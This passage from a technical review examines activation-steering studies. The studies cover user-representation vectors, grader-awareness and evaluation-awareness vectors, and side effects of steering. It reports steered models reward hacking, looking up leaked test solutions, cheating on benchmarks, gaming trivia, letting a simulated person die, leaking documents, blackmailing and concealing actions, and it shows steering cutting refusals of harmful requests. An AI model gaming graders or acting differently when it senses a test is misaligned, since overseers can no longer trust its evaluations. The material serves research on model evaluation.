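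Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments support a weaker claim, that many different vectors produce similar trait scores but not necessarily the same outputs. They added to each steering vector a random vector at right angles to it, and in most conditions the measured traits, such as formality, changed only slightly. The next-token scores changed much more. When they steered Qwen towards politeness, the original vector moved these scores by a distance of 53.1, and adding the random vector moved them by another 53.0. A vector with Jv₀ = 0 would not have moved them at all.

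The weaker claim is still a problem for studies of user representations, whatever the rank of J. A study that measures one average score has one average gradient. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the experimenter could therefore add any of 4,095 independent directions to the steering vector without a first-order effect on the score. Measuring more outputs on more varied prompts adds gradients, and k independent gradients leave 4,096 − k such directions.

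Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that could identify the vector, none of which they tested:

- The traits vary independently of each other, and the activations are a linear mixture of them with suitable noise.
- The true vector has few non-zero entries, and the experimenter observes its effects on several outputs.
- The data come from several settings in which accidental correlations change while the trait's own signal stays the same.
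- The vectors at successive layers are related in a known way.

The third is the most practical for user representations. An experimenter could collect conversations with older and younger users on many topics and in many writing styles, and keep only the part of the activation difference that persists across topics and styles. The definition of equivalence compares only outputs, so two vectors can be equivalent even though real users vary along one and not the other. Measuring h·v for both vectors, using activations from ordinary conversations, would distinguish them.

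### Doses and baselines in Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues used a method they call Belief Self-Distillation to train a compressed user vector, which produced some of the strongest steering of user representations so far. The same training fits a write map, which converts the vector's 128 numbers into a change to the model's activations.

For each pair of user attributes, such as male and female, the researchers tried a range of doses and reported the one that flipped the most answers, provided that no more than 15% of the test items stopped yielding a readable answer. They measured each dose as a multiple of the average length of the activation vector at that layer. They ran the same search for all three kinds of vector in the table.

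| Model | Doses searched (multiples of mean activation norm) | Answers flipped, compressed user vector | Answers flipped, ordinary activations | Answers flipped, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 to 1.91 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.13 to 0.80 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.37 to 2.06 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

At the highest steering strength, the added vector is about twice as long as the average activation it modifies. Holmov and colleagues do not compare their steering strengths with the natural differences between users. Those differences are probably much smaller, because the compressed vectors of different users have an average cosine similarity of around 0.9 (identical directions would give 1). This similarity is between compressed vectors, not residual stream activations, so we cannot use it to calculate what steering strength would match a natural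 difference between users.

The random baseline rules out that any push of this size would work as well. In a stricter comparison, the compressed vector beat the best of three random vectors in 18 of 20 cases for Llama and 15 of 20 for each of the other models, where chance would give about 5. But the training selects the write map for its effect on the answers, so it favors directions with a large g·v, whether or not ordinary conversations move the activations along them. The vector in the "ordinary activations" column is more relevant to normal use, because it is the average difference between real conversations in which the model gave different answers about the user. It beat the random vector by only 6 to 11 percentage points, and for OLMo the stricter comparison found no significant advantage.

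The refusal experiment has a similar baseline. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests. Steering its representation of the user's intent from adversarial to benign cut this to 62%. Steering its representation of the user's gender cut it to 87%, as did random vectors on average. An unrelated vector would therefore produce about 11 points of the 36-point drop, and the other 25 are specific to the intent vector.

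It is less certain what that vector represents, because the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. "User intent" is therefore one of at least four names that fit the vector.

Holmov and colleagues do have evidence that the user vector's position along this direction varies without steering. Across 390 prompts, that position predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse. However, the prompts contained different requests, and a more dangerous request could make the user look more hostile and separately make a refusal more likely. A better test would hold the request fixed, vary what the user says beforehand, and steer by the resulting difference in the user vector.

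A steering vector also depends on the conversations used to find it. In Llama, probes trained on conversations in which users stated an attribute outright ("I don't have much money") scored a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar statements, but only 0.43 at predicting the model's beliefs about users in natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. A steering vector built from such statements may therefore follow a direction along which ordinary users hardly differ.

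### Evidence from naturally occurring shifts

The best reply to these arguments is a study that measured internal shifts without steering. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) gave five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". Every conversation ended with a request for five films. They used 50 pairs for each of nine groups defined by race, gender or age.

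For each pair, they subtracted the neutral conversation's activation at the last token from the cued conversation's and measured the length of the difference, relative to the activation for the film request alone. They averaged this over the ten layers where copying the cued activation into the neutral run changed the next-token probabilities most. This patching is a dose-matched intervention because the copied activation comes from an unmodified run. They then compared this average with two measures of how the recommendations changed: the difference in meaning between the films' plot summaries, and the share of films that GPT-4o associated with the group.

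Recommendations tended to change more when the internal shift was larger. The highest correlation was 0.87, for cues that the user was Asian in Llama-3-8B. Cues that the user was Black changed the recommendations in all five models, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 on plot summaries and 0.72 to 0.85 on the share of associated films. Cues that the user was white did not change the recommendations in any model, and their correlations on plot summaries were at most 0.34.

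Steering doesn't provide this kind of evidence, because here the shifts occur naturally and larger shifts go with larger behavioural effects. Some relationship was inevitable, since two prompts can only get different first words if their activations differ. But the length of the shift would have predicted little if most of the shift had lain in directions that later layers don't use. The measure still doesn't test any particular user representation, because it uses all of Δh, including the remainder r.

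Yan and colleagues came closer to a single direction by averaging the shifts for each attribute and removing the result from the activations during generation. They used directional ablation with adjustable strength, h − α(h·v)v. Ordinary ablation is α = 1, but the headline results use strengths up to α = 5, which reverses the component to −4 times its original value, well beyond the natural range. In Qwen3-8B, with race and age cues both present, the share of films associated with a racial group fell by 0.128 at α = 5. At α = 1 it fell by 0.059, or about 0.3 films in a list of five. A random perturbation matched in size to the deletion produced no such fall.

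Deletion at α = 1 significantly changed the plot summaries as expected in 11 of 18 settings, but reduced the share of associated films in only three. Those three results are reasonable evidence that the direction v contributes to ordinary recommendations. But deletion removes the whole component along v, including any part that is also present in neutral conversations, so its effect may be larger than the cue's contribution.

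The study also found that the effects of different cues may not add up, even at natural doses. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the internal shift was roughly a weighted sum of the separate shifts, with average weights of 0.84 for race and 0.80 for gender in Llama. But the change in the recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the separate changes. A list of only five films may leave too little room for both effects, though Yan and colleagues do not determine where the discrepancy arises. When a conversation reveals several attributes, multiplying a slope by a natural difference can therefore overstate what one of them contributes.

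Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models infer who the user is. A mention of Kwanzaa may affect the answer through its topic alone, as with the miso soup in Neplenbroek and colleagues' conversations. If the user instead mentioned a neighbour's Kwanzaa dinner, the topic would be mostly the same, but the mention would suggest the neighbour's identity, not the user's. If the internal shift and the recommendations stayed the same, the direction would be tracking the topic rather than the user.

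## What else is inside a steering vector built to represent a grader

A steering vector built from mentions of Kwanzaa captures the topic as well as what mentioning it suggests about the user. Vectors built to represent a grader have the same problem. An experimenter typically writes one prompt in which a script will grade the answer and another in which a person will, then subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's. The resulting vector also includes every other difference between the two prompts.

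### How a contrast vector absorbs its wordings

A contrast vector is a difference between two average activations, here taken over the same n tasks under two wordings. If h(t, A) is the activation when task t comes with wording A, then

v = (1/n) Σ [h(tᵢ, A) − h(tᵢ, B)].

Using the same tasks with both wordings, A and B, largely removes the content of the tasks from the steering vector v, because it appears in both terms of the subtraction. Using many tasks averages out accidental differences. Neither step removes a difference that is present in every pair. If A always mentions a machine and a right answer, and B always mentions a person and a quality rating, then v is roughly e + c, where e comes from the change of grader and c from the change in what the grader rewards. Adding more pairs of the same kind would make the estimate of this sum more precise, but would not separate e from c.

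To first order, steering with this vector changes a score by α(g·e + g·c), where g is the gradient from the previous section. A large effect could come from either term, and a null result could mean that they cancel.

The extra content isn't always visible in the prompts. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors for various behaviours also changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Depending on the behaviour, the rate rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%. The paper attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the part of the activations involved in refusal.

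### Steering Qwen towards an automated grader

*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026), an early research update, used a contrast vector on Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair they gave the model the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but told it in one prompt that a script would check whether the answer matched the correct one, and in the other that a person would read the answer and rate its quality. They took the difference between the two prompts' activations at layer 36, just before the model began its reply, and averaged it across the pairs. They then added the resulting vector at that layer at every token position. Positive strengths push the model towards the automated grader and negative strengths towards the human one.

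Some of the tests put the model in simulated scenarios where it could let a man called Kyle die, leak company documents or blackmail someone. Positive steering made the model let Kyle die and leak documents more often, and negative steering made it do both less often. In the blackmail scenario, positive steering slightly improved the model's behavior and negative steering had no effect.

In Machiavelli, a set of text adventure games, positive steering increased power-seeking, killing and physical harm but reduced deception and manipulation. When a vampire attacked the player, the positively steered model shot it and wrote that shooting is usually the safest choice in text adventures. The negatively steered model used a supernatural charm and wrote that a gunshot would violate norms.

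Positive steering also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In some cases the model worked out the right answer, decided that the question looked like trivia, and chose the popular misconception because trivia tests often reward it. On School of Reward Hacks, where each task comes with a grading instruction that the model can exploit, negative steering produced answers that were better but scored lower under that instruction. The researchers had also accidentally left the solutions to a coding test in the repositories' history, and the model looked them up in 6 of 100 attempts with negative steering, 11 without steering and 15 with positive steering.

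Some results don't fit the post's title. On three sycophancy benchmarks, steering towards the human grader made the model more sycophantic. It also made the model cheat more on ImpossibleBench, although the model usually explained to the user what it had done. The post covers one vector and one fairly small model. In preliminary experiments without steering, the researchers reworded prompts to look more or less like automatically graded tasks, which shifted the model's behaviour in the same direction as steering did. Those experiments are more direct evidence about normal use than the steering results are.

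### Separating the grader from the criterion

A reader pointed out in the comments that the script and the person also graded by different criteria. The script checked whether the answer was correct, while the person judged its overall quality. To separate the effect of the grader type from that of the criterion, the reader combined each type of grader with each criterion, using 48 tasks such as naming the capital of Australia.

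| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates its overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluator | MC | MQ |
| Human evaluator | HC | HQ |

Treating each label as the average activation under that wording, the two directions are

evaluator = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)] / 2

criterion = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)] / 2.

The evaluator direction represents a change of grader with the criterion held fixed, and the criterion direction represents a change of criterion with the grader held fixed. Their sum is MC − HQ, the contrast the post used. The reader then compared the post's vector with these two directions and several others.

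| Direction | Cosine with the post's vector |
|---|---|
| Correctness versus overall quality (criterion) | 0.757 |
| Machine versus human evaluator | 0.661 |
| Machine versus human, with no evaluation | 0.535 |
| Mechanical versus warm style | 0.342 |
| Benchmark versus real work | 0.274 |
| Ruthless versus ethical | 0.018 |
| Looking for loopholes versus avoiding them | 0.005 |
| Mentioning automated grading versus not mentioning grading | about 0 |

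The vector therefore has at least as much to do with the criterion as with the grader. Part of the evaluator component isn't about evaluation, because the cosine is still 0.535 when a program or a person only archives the answer. The cosines near zero for ruthlessness and loopholes show that the vector contains little of what those instructions add at layer 36. The vector could still produce ruthless behaviour through its effect on later layers, which only steering can test.

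The reader removed each direction's overlap with the other and steered with what was left. The comparison vector was a single random vector of the same length as the original. Each cell in the next table gives the result at strength −0.3, then at +0.3. The reward-hacking gap is presumably the score under the grading instruction minus the answer's general quality.

| Measure | Original vector | Evaluator only | Criterion only | Random vector |
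|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder rate | 0.14 / 0.84 | 0.32 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Leaking rate | 0.34 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.48 |
| Reward-hacking gap | 5 / 32 | 8 / 30 | 11 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 0.881 / 0.796 | 0.876 / 0.832 | 0.863 / 0.825 | 0.853 / 0.857 |

The reader concluded that the effects on murder and leaking come from the criterion component, while those on reward hacking, truthfulness and personality come from the evaluator component. The evidence is strongest for reward hacking, where the gap grew by 22 points with the evaluator vector and by 5 with the criterion vector, and the random vector had little effect. The evidence for truthfulness is mixed. The two vectors lowered accuracy by similar amounts at strength 0.3 (0.044 and 0.038), and the evaluator vector had a clearly larger effect only at strength 0.1.

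The leaking results are the least secure. The leaking rate was 0.94 with one sign of the random vector and 0.48 with the other, a difference of 46 points. The difference for the original vector was 58 points. All the murder and leaking rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 runs per cell, and with that many runs a 46-point difference is too large to be sampling noise. A vector with no intended meaning can evidently change how often this model leaks documents. The reader considered these scenarios robust only at strength 0.1, but even there the random vector moved leaking by 16 points, the same amount as the original vector but in the opposite direction. The criterion vector moved it by 42 points and the evaluator vector not at all. That favours the criterion, but one random vector isn't enough to show how widely the effects of random vectors vary.

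On the personality questions, both components made the model less agreeable and less open, but they had opposite effects on Machiavellianism, psychopathy and power-seeking. The unsteered model scored 34 out of 100 for Machiavellianism. At +0.3, the evaluator vector raised this score to 44 and the criterion vector lowered it to 27. The original vector left it at 34, although the post had reported an increase. Power-seeking rose from 19 to 42 with the evaluator vector and fell to 13 with the criterion vector.

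This was an informal check that its author called "a bit rushed", and Claude wrote the code. The figures are also inconsistent. The evaluator-only and criterion-only vectors have cosines of 0.45 and 0.46 with the post's vector. The share of the post's vector that lies in the plane of the two directions can then be calculated in two ways that should agree, but one gives √(0.757² + 0.45²) = 0.88 and the other √(0.661² + 0.46²) = 0.81. The reader reported 87%, so the 0.46 is probably wrong or comes from a different calculation. The central objection doesn't depend on these measurements, because the original prompts visibly change two things at once.

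In the comments, the researchers added a test of whether the harm comes from steering towards the automated grader or away from the human one. They built a vector from prompts with a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering towards the human grader again reduced harmful actions in the simulated scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase them. They inferred that the harm comes mostly from steering towards the automated grader. However, this vector also represents the presence of a grader, and its cosine similarity with the matching vector for an automated grader is about 0.8. Steering away from the human grader therefore also steers away from grading in general, which could have hidden an increase in harm. Steering with the vector for the automated grader alone would be a more direct test.

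### Belief, persona, stakes or habit

Perhaps the vector changes what the model expects its grader to reward, and the model answers accordingly. This would explain the reward hacking and the reasoning about trivia tests. The researchers doubt that it explains everything, because it isn't obvious why a script would reward killing Kyle or a less agreeable personality. The simulated scenarios are weaker support for this objection because the random vector also affected behavior in them, though it moved the murder rate much less than the original vector did. The personality changes are better support, because the random vector barely affected personality.

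Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the effect of such beliefs without a steering vector. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a Python construction called a list comprehension, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The *grader gap* is the rate at which the first copy uses list comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does.

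Both copies read about the same grader, the same authority and the same two coding styles, so merely mentioning them cannot produce the gap. The script and human prompts lacked this control. In checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, the gap generally grew over reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit its graders had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Beliefs about a grader can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that the Qwen vector works by changing those beliefs.

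The vector might instead make the model adopt a robotic persona. One commenter suggested that Qwen's training associates the word "human" with honesty and cooperation, so subtracting "human" produces the opposite. The cosine of 0.535 with the archiving prompts is consistent with this. Another commenter proposed steering with a contrast between a number calculated by a program and one calculated by a person. If that vector had the same effects, we wouldn't need grading to explain them. The researchers replied that, in preliminary experiments, a contrast between an AI reward model and a grading script also affected some of the behaviours. Both graders are machines, so a difference between humans and machines probably isn't the whole explanation.

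The model may also take automated grading as a sign that nothing real is at stake, and so play the scenarios as games, as it seemed to do with the vampire. The vector's cosine of 0.274 with the contrast between a benchmark and real work is compatible with this explanation. A commenter suggested keeping the automated grader but telling the model that its actions affect real people. If the harmful behaviour continued, low perceived stakes could not fully explain it.

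The researchers favour context-dependent habits as the explanation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their initial training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *RL creates split personas* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can attach different characters to different contexts. Suppose a coding environment rewards cheating. Training there teaches the model that cheating is acceptable, both in general and in environments like this one. Training elsewhere cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one. A prompt resembling such an environment could then bring out the whole character, including traits that no grader rewarded.

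In the comments, one of the researchers guessed that the effects come almost entirely from a "bag of misaligned heuristics" and have nothing to do with the model being aware of a grader. If that is right, the vector may still carry information about the rater, which the definition of a rater representation requires, but the model doesn't reason about what the rater wants.

The evidence for this reading is thin. *RL creates split personas* presents no new experiments and calls its framework far from proven. It also cites the steering results as evidence for that framework, so it cannot independently confirm an interpretation of them. A sceptical commenter objected that almost any result could count as another split between personas. Steering checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning could test the claim. If the claim is right, the vector should do much less harm in the earlier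 checkpoints.

### Emotion vectors and situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises the same problem about emotion vectors, which Anthropic had used to study its model Claude Mythos Preview. The method derives 171 directions from stories in which characters experience particular emotions. But a story about desperation usually also describes someone running out of options, so the resulting vector could either represent an emotion that drives the model's behaviour or stand in for a representation of the situation.

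When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, its "desperation" reading rose, then fell once the model found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. A passing emotion would produce this pattern, but so would a change from having no options to having one. Peiris finds the second explanation more convincing because the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as the model presented an incorrect proof of an unprovable statement. In earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering towards desperation increased reward hacking without making the text sound desperate.

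Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had analysed these with features from a sparse autoencoder, but reported no emotion readings. If the concealment features are active while the emotion readings don't change, the emotion vectors don't capture concealment, which is an important gap. That result would not show that "desperation" is only a stand-in for having few options during failed tasks, where the desperation reading does respond. To test that, an experimenter could compare stories in which the character has equally few options but feels more or less desperate, and then stories in which the character is equally desperate but has more or fewer options. The reader's four wordings separated the grader from the criterion in the same way.

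### Grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, reports a representation of a rater that Anthropic found mainly by reading activations. To read them, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a method from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation. The descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain false details.

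Anthropic took 50 random tokens from the model's output in each of a set of coding episodes from training, and had Claude judge whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. They usually indicated only that a grader existed, but sometimes indicated that the model was considering how the grader would interpret its actions, which the model's own text almost never mentioned. Both kinds of awareness were more common in environments that Anthropic had classed as at high risk of grader exploitation, and both increased in those environments during training.

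As a check, Anthropic built contrast vectors from the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and longer versions that mentioned training and grading. Within the high-risk environments, activations from episodes already flagged as grader-aware were closer to these vectors than activations from other episodes. The two methods agree, but the longer phrases may also bring in training, correctness or style, so the agreement doesn't show that the vectors represent the grader specifically.

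In a causal test also reported in the system card, Anthropic steered against three such vectors at every layer, at a strength that hardly reduced output quality. In high-risk environments, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell, most of all with the vector that most specifically described exploiting a judge. For comparison, Anthropic used a vector built from one pair of sentences, about a train arriving at and leaving a station. One pair gives little idea of how much the effects of unrelated vectors vary, and Anthropic used five when it steered against evaluation awareness.

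This is evidence that something in the contrast vectors contributes to these habits on training tasks. It is weaker evidence for the descriptions, because Anthropic didn't steer with them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steer with a description by editing it, turning the original and edited versions back into activations, and using the difference. They tried to change Claude Opus 4.6's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" this way, and succeeded about half the time. In a toy setting, they also changed which responses the model predicted would earn a reward.

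Anthropic's causal test has a narrower scope than the Qwen study. Anthropic ran it on another version of Mythos 5, and warns that this version could give significantly different results. It found that steering mainly affected presentation. Steering against grader awareness caused no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. Anthropic didn't test whether grader awareness makes a model more willing to exploit loopholes, and suggests steering towards it to find out. The Qwen experiment came close to testing this, but it compared two kinds of grader, whereas Anthropic's vectors compare having a grader with having none. Højmark and colleagues class Anthropic's findings as evidence of grader awareness, not as direct measurements of whether a model pursues reward.

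Anthropic also edited training prompts to make them look more like real use. The edits reduced the same presentation habits and lowered the reward, but the autoencoder's measure of grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the training prompts must also contribute to those habits.

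## Off-target effects of steering and how to measure them

Before Anthropic steered a model against grader awareness, it had steered earlier models against a related representation, awareness of being tested. In such experiments, it is easy to mistake an off-target effect for an effect of reduced test awareness. If a vector meant to reduce test awareness also makes a model less cautious about doing harm, the model will misbehave more, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it had behaved well only because it recognised the test.

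### Steering against test awareness

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The model was also good at recognising tests, so the low rate could reflect either better behaviour or better detection of tests. In the system card, Anthropic describes inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. Subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate to roughly 8%.

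In February 2026, Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6, this time also steering the model during tests of deception, sycophancy and biology knowledge. According to a passage of the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, inhibiting one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, though not to that of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's other vectors and its random controls had much smaller effects. This is evidence against the simplest objection, that steering with any vector would have had the same effect. But when an experimenter tries several vectors, the one with the largest effect is also the most likely to contain something besides test awareness.

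The test-awareness vector could also capture the recognition of misuse. A model may have to notice that a honeypot invites it to do harm before it can tell that the honeypot is a test. Prompts about tests may therefore differ from prompts about ordinary use in how suspicious they are, and the vector will include any such difference. Subtracting the vector would then make the model worse at noticing harmful requests, so misbehaviour would rise even if believing it was being tested never made the model behave better. An experimenter could check this by steering with the same vector on harmful requests that look entirely real. If the model complies with more of those too, part of the effect is unrelated to tests.

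Another check is to steer a harmless behaviour. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used a model trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not during deployment. A steering vector built before this training suppressed the evaluation behaviour. A weaker sense of what counts as misuse can't explain that result. The experiment shows that the method can work on a behaviour the researchers trained into the model, but not how much of Sonnet 4.5's 8% has the same cause.

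Steering away from test awareness doesn't always make a model behave worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes steering open reasoning models towards and away from test awareness, while a judge model checked their reasoning for signs that they recognised an evaluation or noticed that the data were fake. The effect on compliance varied in size and direction between models. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or comply with a bad request because nothing seems to be at stake. The hypothesis "test awareness affects behaviour" therefore predicts a change but not its sign, and almost any vector can produce a change.

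### The GLM-5 replication

The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's method in a blackmail scenario on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. Smith summarises the results in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. This news article is AI-generated and gives no blackmail rates, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effects.

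The team built its targeted vectors from the contrasts Anthropic had used, mostly between text about an evaluation and text about deployment. It built the control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to either, such as one about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf. The team added the vectors at all layers and used tests of mathematics and tool use to check that the model still worked. According to Smith, the book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the targeted vectors did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often stated that it was in an evaluation.

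Steering changes a score by about α(g·v), so any vector with a component along the gradient g raises the score with one sign and lowers it with the other. Steering at every layer adds one such term per layer. The formula therefore predicts the opposite effects of the two shelves even for a vector with no relevant meaning, provided it is large enough. These effects are no reason to look for a link between shelves and blackmail.

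The book vector also changed test awareness, or at least the test awareness expressed in GLM-5's output, so it was a poor control for this experiment. Anthropic's explanation could still be right, since it implies that anything that raises test awareness should reduce blackmail, including an irrelevant vector. But if a vector about bookshelves can have the same effect, then deriving another vector from sentences about evaluation is little evidence that its effect depends on what those sentences mean. Smith reports that the team thinks Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real evaluation gaming, but that more work is needed to be confident.

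Smith also reports that a single vector could make GLM-5 mention evaluation less often and misbehave less often in the runs where it did not mention it. The drop in misbehavior could come from how the runs are grouped, in which case it would not be evidence against Anthropic's explanation. Suppose that in 100 unsteered runs, the model mentions evaluation in 60 and never blackmails in those, but blackmails in 20 of the other 40, a rate of 50%. If the only effect of steering is that the model no longer mentions evaluation in 30 of the 60, there are now 70 runs without a mention and still 20 cases of blackmail, so the rate falls to 29% although no run's outcome changed. This worry is realistic because, according to the passage Ivanov quotes, Anthropic found very high rates of unstated test awareness in Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario, using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer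 questions about another model's activations.

### Cross-effect matrices

While the GLM-5 team compared a few vectors on one behaviour, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) compared dozens on many behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including thoroughness, initiative and disclosing uncertainty, and built a steering vector for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They kept the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen.

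For each of these vectors, they found the widest range of strengths that did not degrade the text. They then had the model answer 96 prompts, from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones, four times at each of five strengths within that range. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

Let s be the score for behaviour j when the experimenter steers along the vector for behaviour i at strength α. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores, with

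slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over all 20 answers. The average slope over the prompts is M_ij, the entry in row i and column j of the *cross-effect matrix*. The entries where i = j are the intended effects and the rest are side effects. Multiplying a slope by the width of the range gives the total change in the score.

Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or 22 to 33 other behaviours on average for each one steered. The median significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours and steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

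Most of these effects are related. One pattern, running from elaborate to terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Answer length explains at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern doesn't just reflect length. Ong and colleagues also use the participation ratio to estimate that the matrix has 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions. This ratio is usually defined as (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance of each pattern. By that definition, a pattern with 64% of the variance would limit the number of effective dimensions to 1 / 0.64², or about 2.4, so they must have calculated one of the two figures differently. Either way, a few patterns cover most of the side effects.

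This is a problem for a study of user expertise. A vector built from conversations with experts and novices is likely to make answers more or less elaborate, which could by itself cause many other changes. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents. Vectors for five supposedly distinct traits all changed how independently the model acted, and differed only in secondary properties such as which types of tool it used.

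Ong and colleagues found that the cosine between two steering vectors is a poor guide to their side effects. Experimenters often use it to check for side effects, assuming that dissimilar vectors have dissimilar effects, but it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. The best alternative measure of similarity explained 23%. The gradient formula may explain why. The effect of vector vᵢ on score j depends on gⱼ·vᵢ, and the effect of vⱼ on score i depends on gᵢ·vⱼ. These are different quantities, but the cosine between vᵢ and vⱼ is the same in both directions. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant. For instance, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

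The cosine with the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal. Finding that a user vector is nearly at right angles to the refusal direction therefore doesn't show that it has no effect on safety. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to estimate how later layers change a vector, then applying probes for the other behaviours. For the side effects they flagged as large, this method correctly predicted 68% to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. That is accurate enough to help decide which side effects to test first, but not to replace the test.

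### What a slope leaves out

A straight line can't capture damage that occurs when steering in either direction. The results of *TrustMI* (2026), a method for steering how much a model trusts its user, include clear examples. Negative steering strengths reduce trust and positive ones increase it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, for one model, its utility score under an injected attack.

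| Measure | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | α = +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, attack success | 1.1 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 9.3 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, attack success | 2.2 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, utility | 17.7 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 22.7 | 20.4 |

For OLMo's attack success, the slope is (−2 × 2.2 − 7.3 + 16.6 + 2 × 17.8) / 10 = 4.05 points per unit, which describes the data fairly well. Utility fell at every nonzero strength, by 7.7 points at −2 and 5.0 points at +2, but the same calculation gives a slope of 0.60, which would suggest that more trust makes the model slightly more useful.

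Splitting each effect into two parts makes such damage visible. The directional part is half the difference between the results at +α and −α:

D = [s(α) − s(−α)] / 2.

The shared part is their average minus the unsteered result:

C = [s(α) + s(−α)] / 2 − s(0).

In Qwen, steering at −2 cut attack success from 14.3% to 1.1%, and steering at +2 cut it to 9.3%. The directional part is D = (9.3 − 1.1) / 2 = 4.1, and the part shared by both directions is C = (9.3 + 1.1) / 2 − 14.3 = −9.1. More than two thirds of the 13.2-point fall at −2 is therefore shared with steering towards *more* trust, but someone who tested only −2 might attribute the whole fall to distrust. At strength 1, D is 4.3 and C is −2.4, so doubling the strength left the directional part almost unchanged and made the shared part 3.8 times as large, close to the factor of 4 expected of a term that grows with α². In OLMo, 7.8 of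 the 9.2 points by which attack success fell at −2 are directional.

Steering with either sign could make the model more suspicious, for different reasons, so the effect the two signs share isn't necessarily damage. But an experimenter would need further evidence to attribute it to trust. This problem is probably smaller in Ong and colleagues' matrices, because they excluded steering strengths that degraded the text and found only minor departures from a straight line.

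### Suites of side-effect measures

Measuring damage requires outcomes that have nothing to do with the intended change. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, put together a suite of 15 metrics called SteerScope. One measures how clearly an answer expresses the target concept and three concern how well a method generalises and how much it depends on its training data. The other eleven measure side effects:

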